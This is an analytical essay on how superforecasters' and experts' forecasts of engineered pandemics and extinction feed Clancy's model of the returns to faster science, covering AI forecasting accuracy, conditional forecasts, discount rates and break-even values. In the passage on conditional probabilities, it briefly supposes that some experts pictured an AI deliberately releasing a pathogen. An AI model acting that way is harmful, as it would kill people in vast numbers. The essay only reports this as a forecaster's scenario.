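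In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, which means only that the data can't rule out equal accuracy. One of these systems, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on prediction-market questions, which often require judgment about one-off events.

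Superforecasters last answered ForecastBench's questions in 2024, so FRI has to estimate how they would have done since. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those forecasters mostly worked alone and rarely updated their answers. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is fair. FRI itself warns that its extrapolation becomes less reliable with time.

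Contests with live human opponents avoid this problem and support the same conclusion. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The professionals still took the top four places in Wilson's individual ranking. In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by 20 points. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, considers AI and the best human forecasters close. A year earlier, de Neufville had thought that AI could not compete with them.

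These results suggest that AI systems can answer short-run questions about as well as superforecasters for much less money. They don't help much with the disagreement over extinction, because both groups have been tested on the same kind of question, and the evidence that accuracy carries over to 2100 is no better for AI systems than for superforecasters. None of these contests includes domain experts as a separate group.

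Long-run models also need conditional forecasts, such as how likely extinction would be if science sped up. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when FRI tested them about a year earlier. The harder task is to separate cause from coincidence, since faster science might come at a time that is dangerous for other reasons. FRI is studying this with Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can replay from the same saved position with one change to see what that change causes.

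### What 2030 can settle

The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. They cover nuclear weapons, pandemics, global temperature, the cost of green hydrogen, carbon capture, the share of electricity from wind and solar, American spending on computer research, labour force participation in rich countries, and the share of US GDP from software and information services. On some of these questions the two groups agree, so the results won't show which was more accurate. For example, both expected about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each.

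By 2030, we will probably have learned little about which group is more accurate on the dangers themselves. The table shows how much each result should shift the trust of a modeller who starts out trusting both groups equally. A factor of 2 means one group becomes twice as credible as the other on that question. The pathogen forecasts come from Clancy. The first row depends on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on superintelligent AI, declares that AGI exists.

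| Event by the end of 2030 | Superforecasters | Experts | If it happens, factor in favour of experts | If it doesn't, factor in favour of superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 1% | 9% | 9 | 1.09 |
| An engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity | 0.25% | 1.22% | 4.9 | 1.01 |
| A natural pathogen kills over 1% of humanity | 0.5% | 1% | 2 | 1.005 |
| AI kills over 10% of humanity | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 | 1.003 |

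The last column is the superforecasters' probability that the event does not happen divided by the experts'. For an AI catastrophe, that is 99.99% divided by 99.65%, or 1.003. Reaching 2031 without one would give superforecasters almost no additional credibility, because the experts also thought a catastrophe was very unlikely.

Questions about quantities should be more useful. Labour force participation or research spending will end up closer to one group's forecast than the other's whether or not a disaster occurs. FRI will also be able to use these questions to repeat its comparison using forecasts made eight years ahead, and to check whether the most accurate forecasters over that period hold different views on extinction.

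## How is a forecast turned into a model parameter?

Clancy models the returns to science by comparing a world where science continues as usual with one where it pauses for a year. The model includes the danger that new biology will let small groups engineer deadly viruses. Clancy calls the period after this becomes possible the "time of perils", and a pause delays it by a year. Calculating the value of the delay requires two probabilities for each year of the time of perils. The first, called d, is the added chance that a person dies in an engineered pandemic, and the second is the chance that such a pandemic causes human extinction.

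The XPT didn't ask for either number. It asked how likely an engineered pathogen was to kill more than 1% of humanity within five years, and these were the medians:

| By | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.25% | 1.22% | 4.9 |
| 2050 | 1.5% | 8% | 5.3 |
| 2100 | 4% | 10.25% | 2.6 |

In the May 2024 version of the report, Clancy derives a d of 0.0021% from the superforecasters' answers and 0.0385% from the experts'. The yearly extinction risks are 0.00016% for the superforecasters and 0.02286% for the experts. The experts' d is 18 times the superforecasters', and their extinction risk is 143 times as high.

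With today's population, the superforecasters' value of d means about 170,000 extra expected deaths a year, and the experts' means about 3.1 million. *The Economist* estimated that covid-19 caused about 10 million excess deaths in 2021. The superforecasters' d is equivalent to repeating that toll every 60 years, and the experts' to repeating it about every three years.

### Removing the worlds that change first

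A forecaster might give a low probability of a pandemic by 2100 because something else is likely to happen first. For example, a forecaster might be certain that the world as we know it would have a pandemic every year, but see a 90% chance that AI transforms the world before the next one. That forecaster would report only a 10% chance of a pandemic. Clancy's model uses d only for years in which the present epistemic regime still holds, so d should be based on the forecaster's 100% probability of a pandemic in such a year.

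Clancy therefore divides each forecast by the probability that the regime lasts until the date in question:

P(pandemic, if the regime lasts) = P(pandemic) / P(regime lasts)

Two events count as leaving the regime here: extinction from something other than an engineered pathogen, and world GDP growth above 15% in some year. Superforecasters put the probabilities by 2100 at 0.9% and 2.75%, or 3.65% in total. Experts put them at 5.1% and 25%, or 30.1% in total. The correction raises the superforecasters' pandemic forecast for 2100 only from 4% to 4.16%, but it raises the experts' from 10.25% to 14.62%.

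The formula overcorrects somewhat because it treats a pandemic as impossible in any world that leaves the regime before 2100. But a pandemic could strike in 2060, and AI could then transform the economy in 2080. If both yearly risks are constant, allowing for this order of events lowers the experts' figure from 14.6% to about 12%.

The "expert" in this calculation also combines forecasts from different groups. The extinction total comes from all the tournament's experts, the growth forecast from AI specialists, and the pandemic forecast from 14 biosecurity specialists. Clancy acknowledges this in a footnote and argues that it does little harm because experts in different fields gave strongly correlated answers about catastrophes. This is somewhat reassuring, but the biosecurity specialists' corrected forecast depends on their views about explosive growth, which are unknown.

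### Fitting a jump in the yearly risk

The next step converts the corrected forecasts into yearly risks. Clancy assumes that the risk of an engineered pandemic stays at a level q₀ until some year t₁, when the time of perils begins, and then jumps to q₁. The 2030 forecasts give q₀ through the usual hazard formula: 0.04% a year for superforecasters and 0.18% for experts. The 2050 forecasts then have to satisfy

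1 − P₂₀₅₀ = (1 − q₀)^(t₁ − 2023) · (1 − q₁)^(2050 − t₁)

This is one equation with two unknowns, q₁ and t₁, so the modeller has to choose the date, t₁. A later jump means a higher q₁, because the same total risk has to fit into fewer years. Clancy wanted q₁ to be high enough not to understate the danger, but not so high that it implied a short, sharp spike. Clancy chose 2038 for the superforecasters and 2037 for the experts, which gives yearly risks of 0.08% and 0.58%.

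Any jump date between 2030 and about 2040 gives values within 25% of these. A jump in 2045 would fit the forecasts equally well but gives about 0.15% and 1.1%, so the XPT is not evidence that the danger begins around 2038. The appendix also reports the experts' risk inconsistently, as 0.53% in the text and 0.58% in the table and later calculations. The equation supports 0.53%, but using it lowers d by only about 5%.

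Forecasters may not even have expected a jump. Before any correction, the experts' medians imply a yearly risk from engineered pathogens of 0.18% up to 2030, 0.35% from then until 2050 and 0.05% afterwards, which resembles a time of perils. But their forecasts for natural pathogens follow a similar path, from 0.14% to 0.21% to 0.07%, and genetic engineering can't explain that. They may have expected more travel and denser cities to make natural outbreaks worse for a while, or the rise and fall may come partly from the way people spread probability over three dates. Superforecasters' figures for engineered pathogens stay between 0.04% and 0.06%. Clancy calls the evidence for a time of perils weak, which seems right.

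The procedure also can't represent the views of the most worried experts. Clancy tried forecasts near the experts' 90th percentile: 5% by 2030, 10% by 2050 and 25% by 2100. After correction, these implied a yearly risk that fell from about 0.75% to 0.34% and then rose to 0.64%, which doesn't fit a single upward jump. People who answer like this may believe the time of perils has already begun, so Clancy handles their view in a separate version of the model, where pausing science comes too late.

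### Keeping the risk constant

After the jump, the model keeps the yearly risk at its new level for as long as the regime lasts. The experts' forecasts don't support this, because their yearly risk falls from 0.41% in 2030–2050 to 0.13% in 2050–2100, even after the correction. The model's yearly figures of 0.18% until 2037 and 0.58% afterwards imply about a 32% chance of an engineered pandemic by 2100, more than twice the experts' corrected 14.6%. For superforecasters the mismatch is small, 5.4% compared with 4.2%.

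Clancy defends the constant rate as cautious because a higher risk in later years reduces the measured benefits of science. The constant rate also distorts d less than one would expect from the 32%. Clancy fits the number of very large pandemics to separate forecasts for 2100, so almost all of the excess is in smaller pandemics, which contribute only about a sixth of the experts' d.

There are no forecasts for the years after 2100, so the model assumes that the danger continues. By then, though, people may have learned to stop engineered pandemics or to make worse ones.

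### From pandemics to deaths

Converting pandemic forecasts into mortality requires average death tolls. Clancy's own assumption is an average toll of 2% of humanity for pandemics that kill 1% to 10%, and 20% for larger ones that stop short of extinction. Raising the 20% figure to 40% would increase the superforecasters' d by about 60% and the experts' by about 25%.

The forecasts help estimate how often the larger toll applies. Clancy uses median probabilities of 0.85% from superforecasters and 4% from experts for a catastrophe from an engineered pathogen by 2100, slightly above the 0.8% and 3% that Williams reports. To match the medians Clancy uses, about 16% of survivable pandemics must be catastrophes under the superforecasters' forecasts and 12% under the experts', so the superforecasters are more pessimistic on this one point.

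For extinction by 2100, the starting medians are 0.01% for superforecasters and 1% for experts. Clancy assumes that nobody can make an extinction-capable virus until the time of perils begins, so the whole probability falls in the 62 or 63 years after that. He intends this assumption to favor the case for delay. If extinction risk instead rose by the same proportion as pandemic risk, the increase at the start of the time of perils would be about 0.00007% a year for superforecasters and 0.015% for experts. Both are well below Clancy's figures, and the ratio between them is closer to 200 than to 143.

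The model can now add up the deaths. For experts, expected yearly mortality in the time of perils is

2% × 0.49% + 20% × 0.0669% + 100% × 0.0228% ≈ 0.0460%

Subtracting the 0.0075% that already applied before the jump gives a d of 0.0385%. For superforecasters, d is 0.0041% minus 0.0020%, or 0.0021%.

### Where the gap grows

The table follows the gap in d through the calculation, starting from the 2050 forecasts because they determine the size of the jump.

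| Quantity | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic by 2050, as forecast | 1.5% | 8% | 5.3 |
| Pandemic by 2050, if the regime lasts | 1.52% | 9.06% | 6.0 |
| Yearly pandemic risk after the jump | 0.08% | 0.58% | 7.3 |
| Increase in yearly risk at the jump | 0.04% | 0.40% | 10 |
| Added mortality from survivable pandemics | 0.0019% | 0.0157% | 8 |
| Added mortality including extinction (d) | 0.0021% | 0.0385% | 18 |

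Subtracting the earlier risk widens the gap because the superforecasters' yearly risk doubles at the jump, while the experts' more than triples. The biggest change comes in the last row. Although d is supposed to measure ordinary mortality, the small chance of extinction accounts for about 8% of the superforecasters' d and 59% of the experts'.

Some of the growth in the ratio comes from rounding. The superforecasters' increase of 0.04% is the difference between two small rounded numbers, and with more decimal places it is 0.047%. Using unrounded figures at every step, and 0.53% for the experts' yearly risk, reduces the final ratio from 18 to about 15.

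Most of the 143-fold gap in extinction risk was already present when FRI asked the two groups about extinction, because their answers were a hundredfold apart. Their forecasts of pandemics that kill 1% of humanity differed by a factor of at most about five. Correcting for the regime raises the experts' extinction probability from 1% to 1.43% and barely changes the superforecasters', which increases the ratio to about 137. Rounding the superforecasters' yearly figure to 0.00016% then raises it to 143.

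The conversion roughly triples the disagreement about deaths, but most of the disagreement about extinction was already in the original forecasts. The results therefore depend heavily on those extinction forecasts, and the experts' median rests on only seven of them. If the middle expert had written 0.1% instead of 1%, the experts' yearly extinction risk would be a tenth as high, and their d would fall by almost half, to about 0.02%.

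Combining medians from different questions adds another uncertainty. Clancy's figures imply that an engineered pandemic has a 3.9% chance of causing extinction according to the experts and 0.2% according to the superforecasters, but perhaps nobody in either group believes their group's figure. Suppose three people put the probability of an engineered pandemic at 2%, 10% and 30%, and the probability of extinction from one at 1%, 0.01% and 1.5%, respectively. The medians are 10% and 1%, which suggests that one such pandemic in ten would cause extinction. The three people's own answers imply one in two, one in 1,000 and one in 20. A modeller with access to the individual answers could avoid this problem by running the whole calculation separately for each forecaster and taking the median of the results.

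### The yearly chance of leaving the regime

The correction for worlds that change first is based on yearly exit rates of 0.05% for superforecasters and 0.46% for experts. Counting any catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity as an exit raises the experts' rate to 0.7%. But Clancy uses 2% for both groups when running the model.

He gives two reasons for going higher. The XPT's forecasts stop at 2100, and extinction and explosive growth aren't the only changes that could make past trends useless. The 2% is a sum of three parts from other sources:

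- 1.6% for transformative AI. A panel at Open Philanthropy, where Clancy worked, gave probabilities from about 10% to 45% that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2043. A yearly 1.6% gives 27.5% by that date, the middle of the range.
- 0.08% for extinction from causes other than AI, based on Ord's estimates in *The Precipice*.
- 0.3% for a major break in economic trends. The economist Thomas Philippon found one such break in productivity growth since the industrial revolution, which Clancy dates to 1700, so the rate is about one in 300 years.

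This is a rough estimate, and most of it comes from the AI part. At an exit rate of 2% a year, the regime has an even chance of ending within 34 years, compared with about 350 years at 0.2%, which is roughly the middle of the XPT's range. The higher rate, however, limits the harm from guessing about the distant future. If each year is weighted by the chance that the regime has survived until then, about 21% of the total weight falls after 2100 at 2%, and 86% at 0.2%.

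The model doesn't represent either group's view of the future. A 2% exit rate implies a 79% chance of leaving the regime by 2100, while the two groups' own answers imply chances of 3.65% and 30.1%. It is reasonable to interpret people's forecasts using their own beliefs and then run the model on someone else's. But the version that uses the superforecasters' pathogen risk combines it with a view of AI that most superforecasters rejected, so readers shouldn't take its output as what superforecasters would conclude about science.

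### Asking for the conditional probability directly

Clancy had to infer every conditional probability from answers to other questions, and these inferences could adjust a forecast in the wrong direction. He assumes that pandemics stop once AI has transformed the economy. But Williams suggests that some experts may have been thinking of an AI that deliberately releases a pathogen. If so, they consider a pandemic more likely in a world with very powerful AI, and the correction should lower their forecast for a world without it. If AI's transformation of the economy made no difference to the risk, the forecast should not be corrected.

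Williams recommended that future surveys ask for conditional forecasts, and the Forecasting Research Institute later did so. Its *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters. The survey asked for the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that would change if AI gained particular abilities. The median expert gave 0.3% as a baseline and 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. The superforecasters' answers were similar.

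A modeller could use these numbers almost as they are, because they are already yearly and conditional. They show a fivefold jump, larger than the one Clancy inferred for either group, and the groups differ very little. However, an epidemic that kills 1% of humanity is about 800 times as deadly as one that just meets the survey's threshold.

The survey also shows how much the risk could depend on policy, which Clancy's constant rate leaves out. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and at 0.4% if there were also safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA.

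Direct questions can also mislead, because the condition may not mean what forecasters think it means. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists on a written test only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. A modeller following the survey would then have raised the yearly risk to 1.5%. A randomised trial later tested whether language models helped people carry out real laboratory work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the models helped much less than forecasters had expected, and that most forecasters then slightly lowered their estimates of the risk in 2028. The high test score had evidently come well before the practical ability that people were worried about. Superforecasters predicted the trial's results more accurately than the biosecurity and virology experts.

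Another approach is to estimate each step of an attack and multiply the estimates. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* does this using historical cases and expert judgment. If AI let an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan attacks, the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That would mean about 12,000 more expected deaths a year. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave similar medians.

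Those 12,000 deaths are about a fourteenth of what the superforecasters' d implies and less than a two-hundredth of what the experts' does. The estimate covers only lone attackers and implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Clancy's figures cover only pandemics that kill at least 80 million people, so the two methods agree less than their similar yearly probabilities suggest.

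## Does faster science still pay when one group's numbers replace the other's?

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Clancy imagined that a better way to choose research projects makes science run 10% faster. After ten years, science is a year ahead of where it would have been. New medicines arrive a year sooner, but so does any cheap technique for engineering a deadly virus. He said the extra year could matter if very capable AI arrives in year ten and can protect people against such viruses, because a technique that might have done little harm in year ten could cause a disaster in year nine.

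Clancy ran Open Philanthropy's grants for improving science, so he had a practical reason to ask whether the extra year is worth having. If the answer had been no, the foundation might have spent the money on something else, though it would not have obstructed research. Funding only safe research is a partial solution at best, because reforms such as easier visas for skilled migrants speed up science of every kind, and nobody can reliably predict where a line of work will lead. Demand for video games, for example, helped pay for the chips that later made large language models possible.

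### A parent's choice

Clancy introduces the trade-off with a parent whose child will be born just as the time of perils begins. The parent can delay the perils a year by giving up a year of science. If the child dies in an engineered pandemic, the grandchild is never born. An extra year of danger therefore lowers the family's expected wellbeing by 2dU, where U is the wellbeing of one lifetime and d is the added yearly chance of death.

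The benefits of that year of science come too late for the child, but the grandchild gets them in two forms. Income is 0.25% higher for life. Under Clancy's utility function, u = 2 + ln(income relative to today), this adds about 0.0025 to a year worth 2, a gain of 0.125%. Better medicine also lengthens the grandchild's life by about 0.26%. The year of science is worth having if

2dU < (0.00125 + 0.00261)U

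which puts the break-even d at 0.193%, or about 0.2%. The experts' forecasts imply a d of 0.0385%, a fifth of that, and the superforecasters' imply 0.0021%, about a ninetieth.

A parent who also cares about great-grandchildren should accept more danger. Three lives are then at risk and two benefit, so the break-even d rises to 0.26%, and it approaches 0.39% as the parent counts more generations, provided the benefits of science last. If they fade after a generation or two, looking further ahead makes the extra year less attractive.

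### From one family to everyone

The full model makes the same comparison for everyone alive in each future year, discounted at the 2% exit rate. Clancy estimates that a pause would eventually cut one year's growth in income per head from 1% to 0.75%. About 30% of the value of new technology comes from inventions that draw directly on science, and he assumes a pause would halve progress on those. Another 50% comes from inventions that draw on science indirectly, where he assumes progress would fall by a fifth. Together these losses reduce growth by a quarter. He also credits science with 56% of the gains in life expectancy. He acknowledges that the half and the fifth are guesses.

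The benefits of faster science take 74 years to arrive. Patents and productivity data suggest that a discovery takes about 20 years to become a technology in rich countries. Clancy adds 54 years for the technology to reach the average person in the world, because world incomes trail those of the leading countries by about 60 years and world life expectancy trails by about 48. The danger comes much sooner, since the time of perils starts in 15 years and a virus can cross borders in weeks. If the chance of leaving the present regime is 2% a year, there is only a 22% chance that it lasts until the benefits begin.

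Clancy ran two versions of the model. In the simplified one, population grows by 0.6% a year, and a pause permanently lowers this to 0.5967%. That tiny difference compounds forever, which makes the health benefits of science very large. In the realistic version, 130 million people are born every year whatever happens to science, further health gains become harder to achieve, and a pause sets medicine back by about seven months.

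The table gives the value of a dollar spent on science, as a multiple of the value of giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. The "danger" column covers only the years before the benefits arrive. Later deaths reduce the values in the other columns.

| Health model | Forecasts used | Danger | Income | Health | Health and income combined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified | No time of perils | 0 | 68 | 175 | 88 | 331 |
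| Simplified | Superforecasters | −2 | 68 | 173 | 88 | 326 |
| Simplified | Experts | −33 | 65 | 135 | 73 | 239 |
| Realistic | No time of perils | 0 | 39 | 25 | 5 | 69 |
| Realistic | Superforecasters | −1 | 39 | 25 | 5 | 68 |
| Realistic | Experts | −18 | 39 | 23 | 4 | 48 |

Replacing the superforecasters' numbers with the experts' lowers the return by 27% in the simplified health model and 29% in the realistic one. That is a substantial loss, but faster science is still easily worthwhile. The choice of health model has a much larger effect, changing the return about fivefold. Clancy prefers the realistic model, partly because it fits population forecasts better.

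The danger would cancel the benefits of faster science at a d of 0.1545% in the simplified model and 0.1315% in the realistic one. The first figure is equivalent to pandemics that kill half of humanity about every 320 years, or 1% of it every six and a half years. It is four times the experts' d and 74 times the superforecasters'. The result also depends little on when the perils begin. If they would start next year unless science paused, the simplified model's returns are 325 with the superforecasters' d and 227 with the experts', hardly lower than before.

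### Adding the loss of the future

The years after the present regime no longer cancel out once faster science can make extinction more likely, so Clancy subtracts a term from the value of a year of science:

V₀ − V₀′ = (V_SQ − V_PS) − dₓ · [(1 − p) / (1 − p(1 − dₓ))] · E[V*]

The first bracket is the result from the previous table, the value of the status quo minus the value of the pause. The yearly risk of extinction in the time of perils is dₓ, the yearly chance of staying in the present regime is p, and E[V*] is the expected value of everything after the regime ends. The fraction in square brackets is the probability that the regime ends before an engineered pandemic causes human extinction. It is 99.99% with the superforecasters' numbers and 98.9% with the experts', so treating it as 1 changes little. The additional expected loss from a year of science is then one year's extinction risk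 times the value of the future.

Setting the whole expression to zero gives the break-even value of the future. In population-years, it is very nearly the gain from a year of science divided by dₓ:

| Health model | Forecasts used | Gain from a year of science (population-years) | Yearly extinction risk | Break-even value of the future (population-years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified | Superforecasters | 0.145 | 0.00016% | 90,964 |
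| Realistic | Superforecasters | 0.030 | 0.00016% | 18,967 |
| Simplified | Experts | 0.107 | 0.02286% | 472 |
| Realistic | Experts | 0.021 | 0.02286% | 95 |

In the realistic model, a year of science is worth 8 to 11 days of everyone's present wellbeing. That is a large benefit for one year's research budget, but it is small compared with even a slight chance of losing everything.

The break-even values for the two groups differ by a factor of about 200. Most of this difference comes from the 143-fold gap in extinction risk, and the rest from the lower gains under the experts' forecasts.

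For a reader who values the future at 1,000 population-years and accepts the realistic health model, a dollar of science is worth 64 times the benchmark with the superforecasters' numbers, barely less than before. With the experts' numbers, it is worth −459 times the benchmark, so science does far more harm than good.

These break-even values are less precise than their five digits suggest. The extinction term assumes that the perils start now, but the gains in the table assume that they start in 15 years, by which time the regime may already have ended. Correcting this would raise all four values by more than a third. The realistic model also has an error in the other direction. It fixes the number of births, so births continue even after an extinction, and the model therefore understates the loss from extinction within the present regime. Neither error is nearly large enough to close a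 gap of 200.

The numbers have also changed between versions. *Report on the Desirability of Science Given New Biotech Risks*, Clancy's forum post on an earlier version, gives a preferred return of 220, compared with about 60 in the May 2024 version. The earlier break-even values were 400 to 1,000 population-years for the experts and 66,500 to 178,000 for the superforecasters. All of these figures have since fallen by factors of two to four, but the experts' break-even values remain far below the superforecasters'.

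The Unjournal later commissioned three evaluations of the model, including Hinge's *Evaluation 1 of “The Returns to Science”* (2024) and Lewis's *Evaluation 3 of “The Returns to Science”* (2024). The package includes a replication, and Clancy responded in *Authors’ response to Unjournal evaluations of “The Returns to Science”* (2024).

### How much future is enough?

The XPT's forecasts of future births offer one way to judge whether these thresholds are high. The median superforecaster expected 500 billion births, or roughly 4,600 population-years at today's incomes if each person lives 73 years. The experts expected 135 billion, or about 1,200 population-years. Superforecasters who apply their own risk estimate to their own birth forecast should therefore want science to continue, while experts who do the same should want the pause. Swapping the birth forecasts changes neither answer, so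 the difference comes from the extinction forecasts.

This comparison uses medians and ignores income growth, and both choices make the future look less valuable. At ten times today's income, a year of life is worth 2 + ln 10, or about 4.3, instead of 2. Clancy applies this to the economist Tyler Cowen's view that some 10 billion people will live on Earth for centuries, but not for 50,000 years. Over centuries, the experts' numbers are already a serious concern. If Cowen expected a population ten times as rich to last more than 10,000 years, faster science might not be worth the risk even with the superforecasters' numbers.

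A modeller can also express the thresholds as discount rates. Clancy assumes a constant population and 1% yearly growth in income, and gives each year a weight of ρ relative to the year before. In population-years, with G = 0.01, the future is then worth

λ = 1/(1 − ρ) + (G/2) · ρ/(1 − ρ)²

The formula gives 18,967 population-years when ρ is 0.99946, a discount rate of about 0.05% a year, and 95 when the rate is about 1.4%. The report states the 1.4% rate correctly, but the weight it prints for the second case, 0.99526, is wrong. That weight implies a rate of 0.47% and gives 432 population-years, a figure from the earlier version. The correct weight is about 0.986.

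The same formula shows what more familiar rates imply:

| Yearly discount rate | Value of the future (population-years) | With superforecasters' numbers | With experts' numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 62 | Continue | Continue |
| 1.1% | 132 | Continue | Depends on the health model |
| 0.2% | 1,750 | Continue | Pause |
| 0.1% | 6,000 | Continue | Pause |
| 0.01% | 510,000 | Pause | Pause |

The US government's 2023 guidance on cost-benefit analysis used a discount rate of 1.1% for the most distant effects. Tom Davidson used 0.2% in a 2022 report on the returns to research, and the Stern Review used 0.1%. At 0.2% and 0.1%, whether faster science is worthwhile depends entirely on whose extinction forecast the modeller uses. The two groups' forecasts give the same answer only if the discount rate is high or even closer to zero.

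The superforecasters' threshold of 0.05% is uncertain because it depends heavily on the assumption that incomes keep growing by 1% a year. That assumption accounts for about 90% of the 18,967 population-years, and it would make people about 100 million times as rich as today after 1,850 years. If incomes never grew, a pause would be better under the superforecasters' forecasts only if the discount rate were below about 0.005%. The experts' threshold would fall only from 1.4% to about 1.05%, which is still an ordinary discount rate.

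### Is it reasonable to discount the future this way?

Readers of the forum post objected strongly to a constant discount rate. At 0.47% a year, people living 10,000 years from now count for less than a billionth of a billionth as much as people today. One commenter argued that, by that standard, someone in the Stone Age should have accepted the loss of all present civilisation for a slightly better meal. Others replied that nobody in the Stone Age faced such a choice, and that discounting reflects how little anyone can know about an action's effects so far ahead.

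The reply works for most policies, because their effects become impossible to trace. It is much weaker for extinction, because anyone can predict that there will be no people in 10,000 years. The objection is therefore a problem for a reader who accepts the experts' risk estimate and relies on a discount rate above 1% to justify continuing science. The objection is weaker at 0.05%, where wellbeing 10,000 years away still has about 0.5% of its present weight.

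The commenter suggested a rate that falls over time, from 1% for the next few years to 0.1% for a few centuries and 0.01% for a few thousand years. Suppose the first period lasts ten years, the second lasts 300, and the last rate then applies forever. With no income growth, the future is worth about 7,000 population-years, far above the experts' thresholds but below the superforecasters'. With 1% income growth forever, it is worth about 350,000, and a pause is better on the superforecasters' numbers too.

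Space settlement could have the same effect. If the population grew a thousandfold, it would take only 19 years to reach the superforecasters' lower threshold. A reader who gave a 10% chance to such a population lasting 1,000 years would value the future at 100,000 population-years or more, and would prefer the pause whichever group was right. But this assumes that a thousand times as many people are a thousand times as valuable, and another commenter pointed out that many philosophers and most of the public don't share this view. Someone who cares more about whether humanity survives than about how many people it contains can't use the formula in this way.

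The model also leaves out animals. A reader asked whether including them would change the result, since science has helped factory farming expand. It could, and the effect on the first set of results might be large, because they include all the benefits of higher incomes but not the suffering of extra livestock.

### If the dangerous knowledge already exists

A pause in science is useful only if the time of perils depends on discoveries nobody has made yet. The necessary biology may already be in published papers, and AI could make it usable by people without years of laboratory training. Clancy argues that academic science doesn't drive AI progress much at present, so pausing science would do little to delay such AI.

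In this case the danger is the same with or without the pause, so the extinction term drops out of the comparison. The simplified model's return is 330 with the superforecasters' numbers and 305 with the experts'. The experts' figure is lower than the 331 for a world without perils because more people die before they can enjoy the benefits, but no level of risk short of certain death makes the pause worthwhile.

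A modeller who is unsure whether a pause would still work can multiply the extinction term by the probability that it would. If that probability is one half, the break-even value of the future doubles, to roughly 190 population-years in the realistic model with the experts' numbers. This helps the case for science, but a factor of two is small compared with the difference between the groups. For the experts' break-even value to match the superforecasters', the modeller would have to be about 99.5% sure that a pause would no longer work.

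### If faster science also shortens the danger

Science might end the time of perils as well as start it, through better vaccines, earlier detection of outbreaks or protective equipment. Clancy's main model excludes this possibility, but he considers it plausible because scientists tend to do more research on a threat once it appears. Funding by the US National Institutes of Health roughly tracks the number of deaths each disease causes, and its infectious-disease institute grew quickly after AIDS appeared and again when the government feared bioterrorism. After May 2020, about 5% of new scientific papers were about covid-19.

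This is good evidence that scientists would respond to an engineered pandemic, but weaker evidence that they would succeed. A response that begins after the first attack may also be too late to prevent extinction. But Clancy notes that the XPT's participants thought a survivable engineered pandemic was much more likely than one that ends humanity, so a survivable one would probably come first and serve as a warning.

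How much this helps depends on whether science speeds up once or permanently. A permanent 10% increase in speed turns 30 years of danger into about 27, which could lower the total risk. One extra year of science before the perils begin would only move their start and end forward together. The danger would last just as long, but it would be likelier to arrive before something else, such as transformative AI, changes the world. If the perils last D years, the extra extinction risk is the original figure multiplied by

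1 − pᴰ

With p at 0.98, this is 0.33 for perils that last 20 years and 0.64 for perils that last 50. The break-even value of the future therefore triples in the first case and rises by about half in the second. The extra risk would vanish only if the regime were certain to last.

A reader of the forum post asked what would happen if the risk grew gradually instead of jumping. By the same reasoning, an extra year of science brings each increase forward by a year, so the harm depends mainly on how high the risk eventually rises. A gradual rise to the same level does slightly less harm than a jump, because the regime may end before the later increases.

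Better science could also make the perils less severe. Clancy assumes that a year's progress cuts the new dangers by 0.26%, the same proportion as for ordinary mortality. This raises the break-even values by only about 17%, to 111 population-years in the realistic model with the experts' numbers and 22,246 with the superforecasters'. Faster science would have to cut the yearly risk by about 2% to lower extinction risk overall. With a 2% chance of ending each year, the period of peril lasts 50 years on average, so one more year adds about 2% to humanity's exposure.

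Clancy has another argument that faster science favours defence. New techniques are expensive at first, so governments and large companies get them before small groups do. If the stock of techniques grows by a fraction g each year and small groups are T years behind, large organisations have (1 + g)ᵀ times as many to work with. With a 20-year lag, that is 1.49 times as many at 2% growth and 1.81 times as many at 3%. This argument rests on the number of techniques, but an attacker may need only one that works. AI could also shorten the lag.

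### From the model to grants

In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Clancy used the model to explain why Open Philanthropy funded work on improving science. The world spends about $360 billion a year on science. If a programme costing $1 billion a year made that spending 10% more productive (Clancy said he had made up the 10%), the gain would be equivalent to another $36 billion of science. At $70 of social value per dollar, the programme would produce about $2.5 trillion a year, more than 2,000 times its cost.

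The $70 figure leaves out extinction. For a reader who values the future at 1,000 population-years, including extinction would hardly change the answer with the superforecasters' risk estimate. With the experts' estimate, a programme that made science 10% more productive would be one of the most harmful things a foundation could fund. A larger speed-up would only multiply the harm.

Clancy recommends pursuing faster science and lower biological risk as separate goals, without worrying much about how they interact. But a foundation could fund a safety programme that cut the yearly extinction risk by 2%, enough to offset the danger from an extra year of science, without also speeding up science. With the programme in place, the extra year would still bring 98% of its original danger, so a reader who accepts the experts' numbers and values the future at 1,000 population-years should fund the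 safety work and not the faster science.

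## What do the estimates imply in models of AI, growth and extinction?

In Clancy's model, AI is mostly a reason the present regime might end. Other economists have modelled AI as a technology that could make everyone rich or kill everyone. They ask how much danger is worth accepting, how much to spend on reducing it, and whether investors expect either outcome. A modeller can put the XPT's median probabilities of extinction from AI by 2100 into each of these models, using either the superforecasters' 0.38% or the AI experts' 3%. The answer sometimes depends on which figure the modeller picks, and sometimes much more on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer.

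### The highest risk worth accepting

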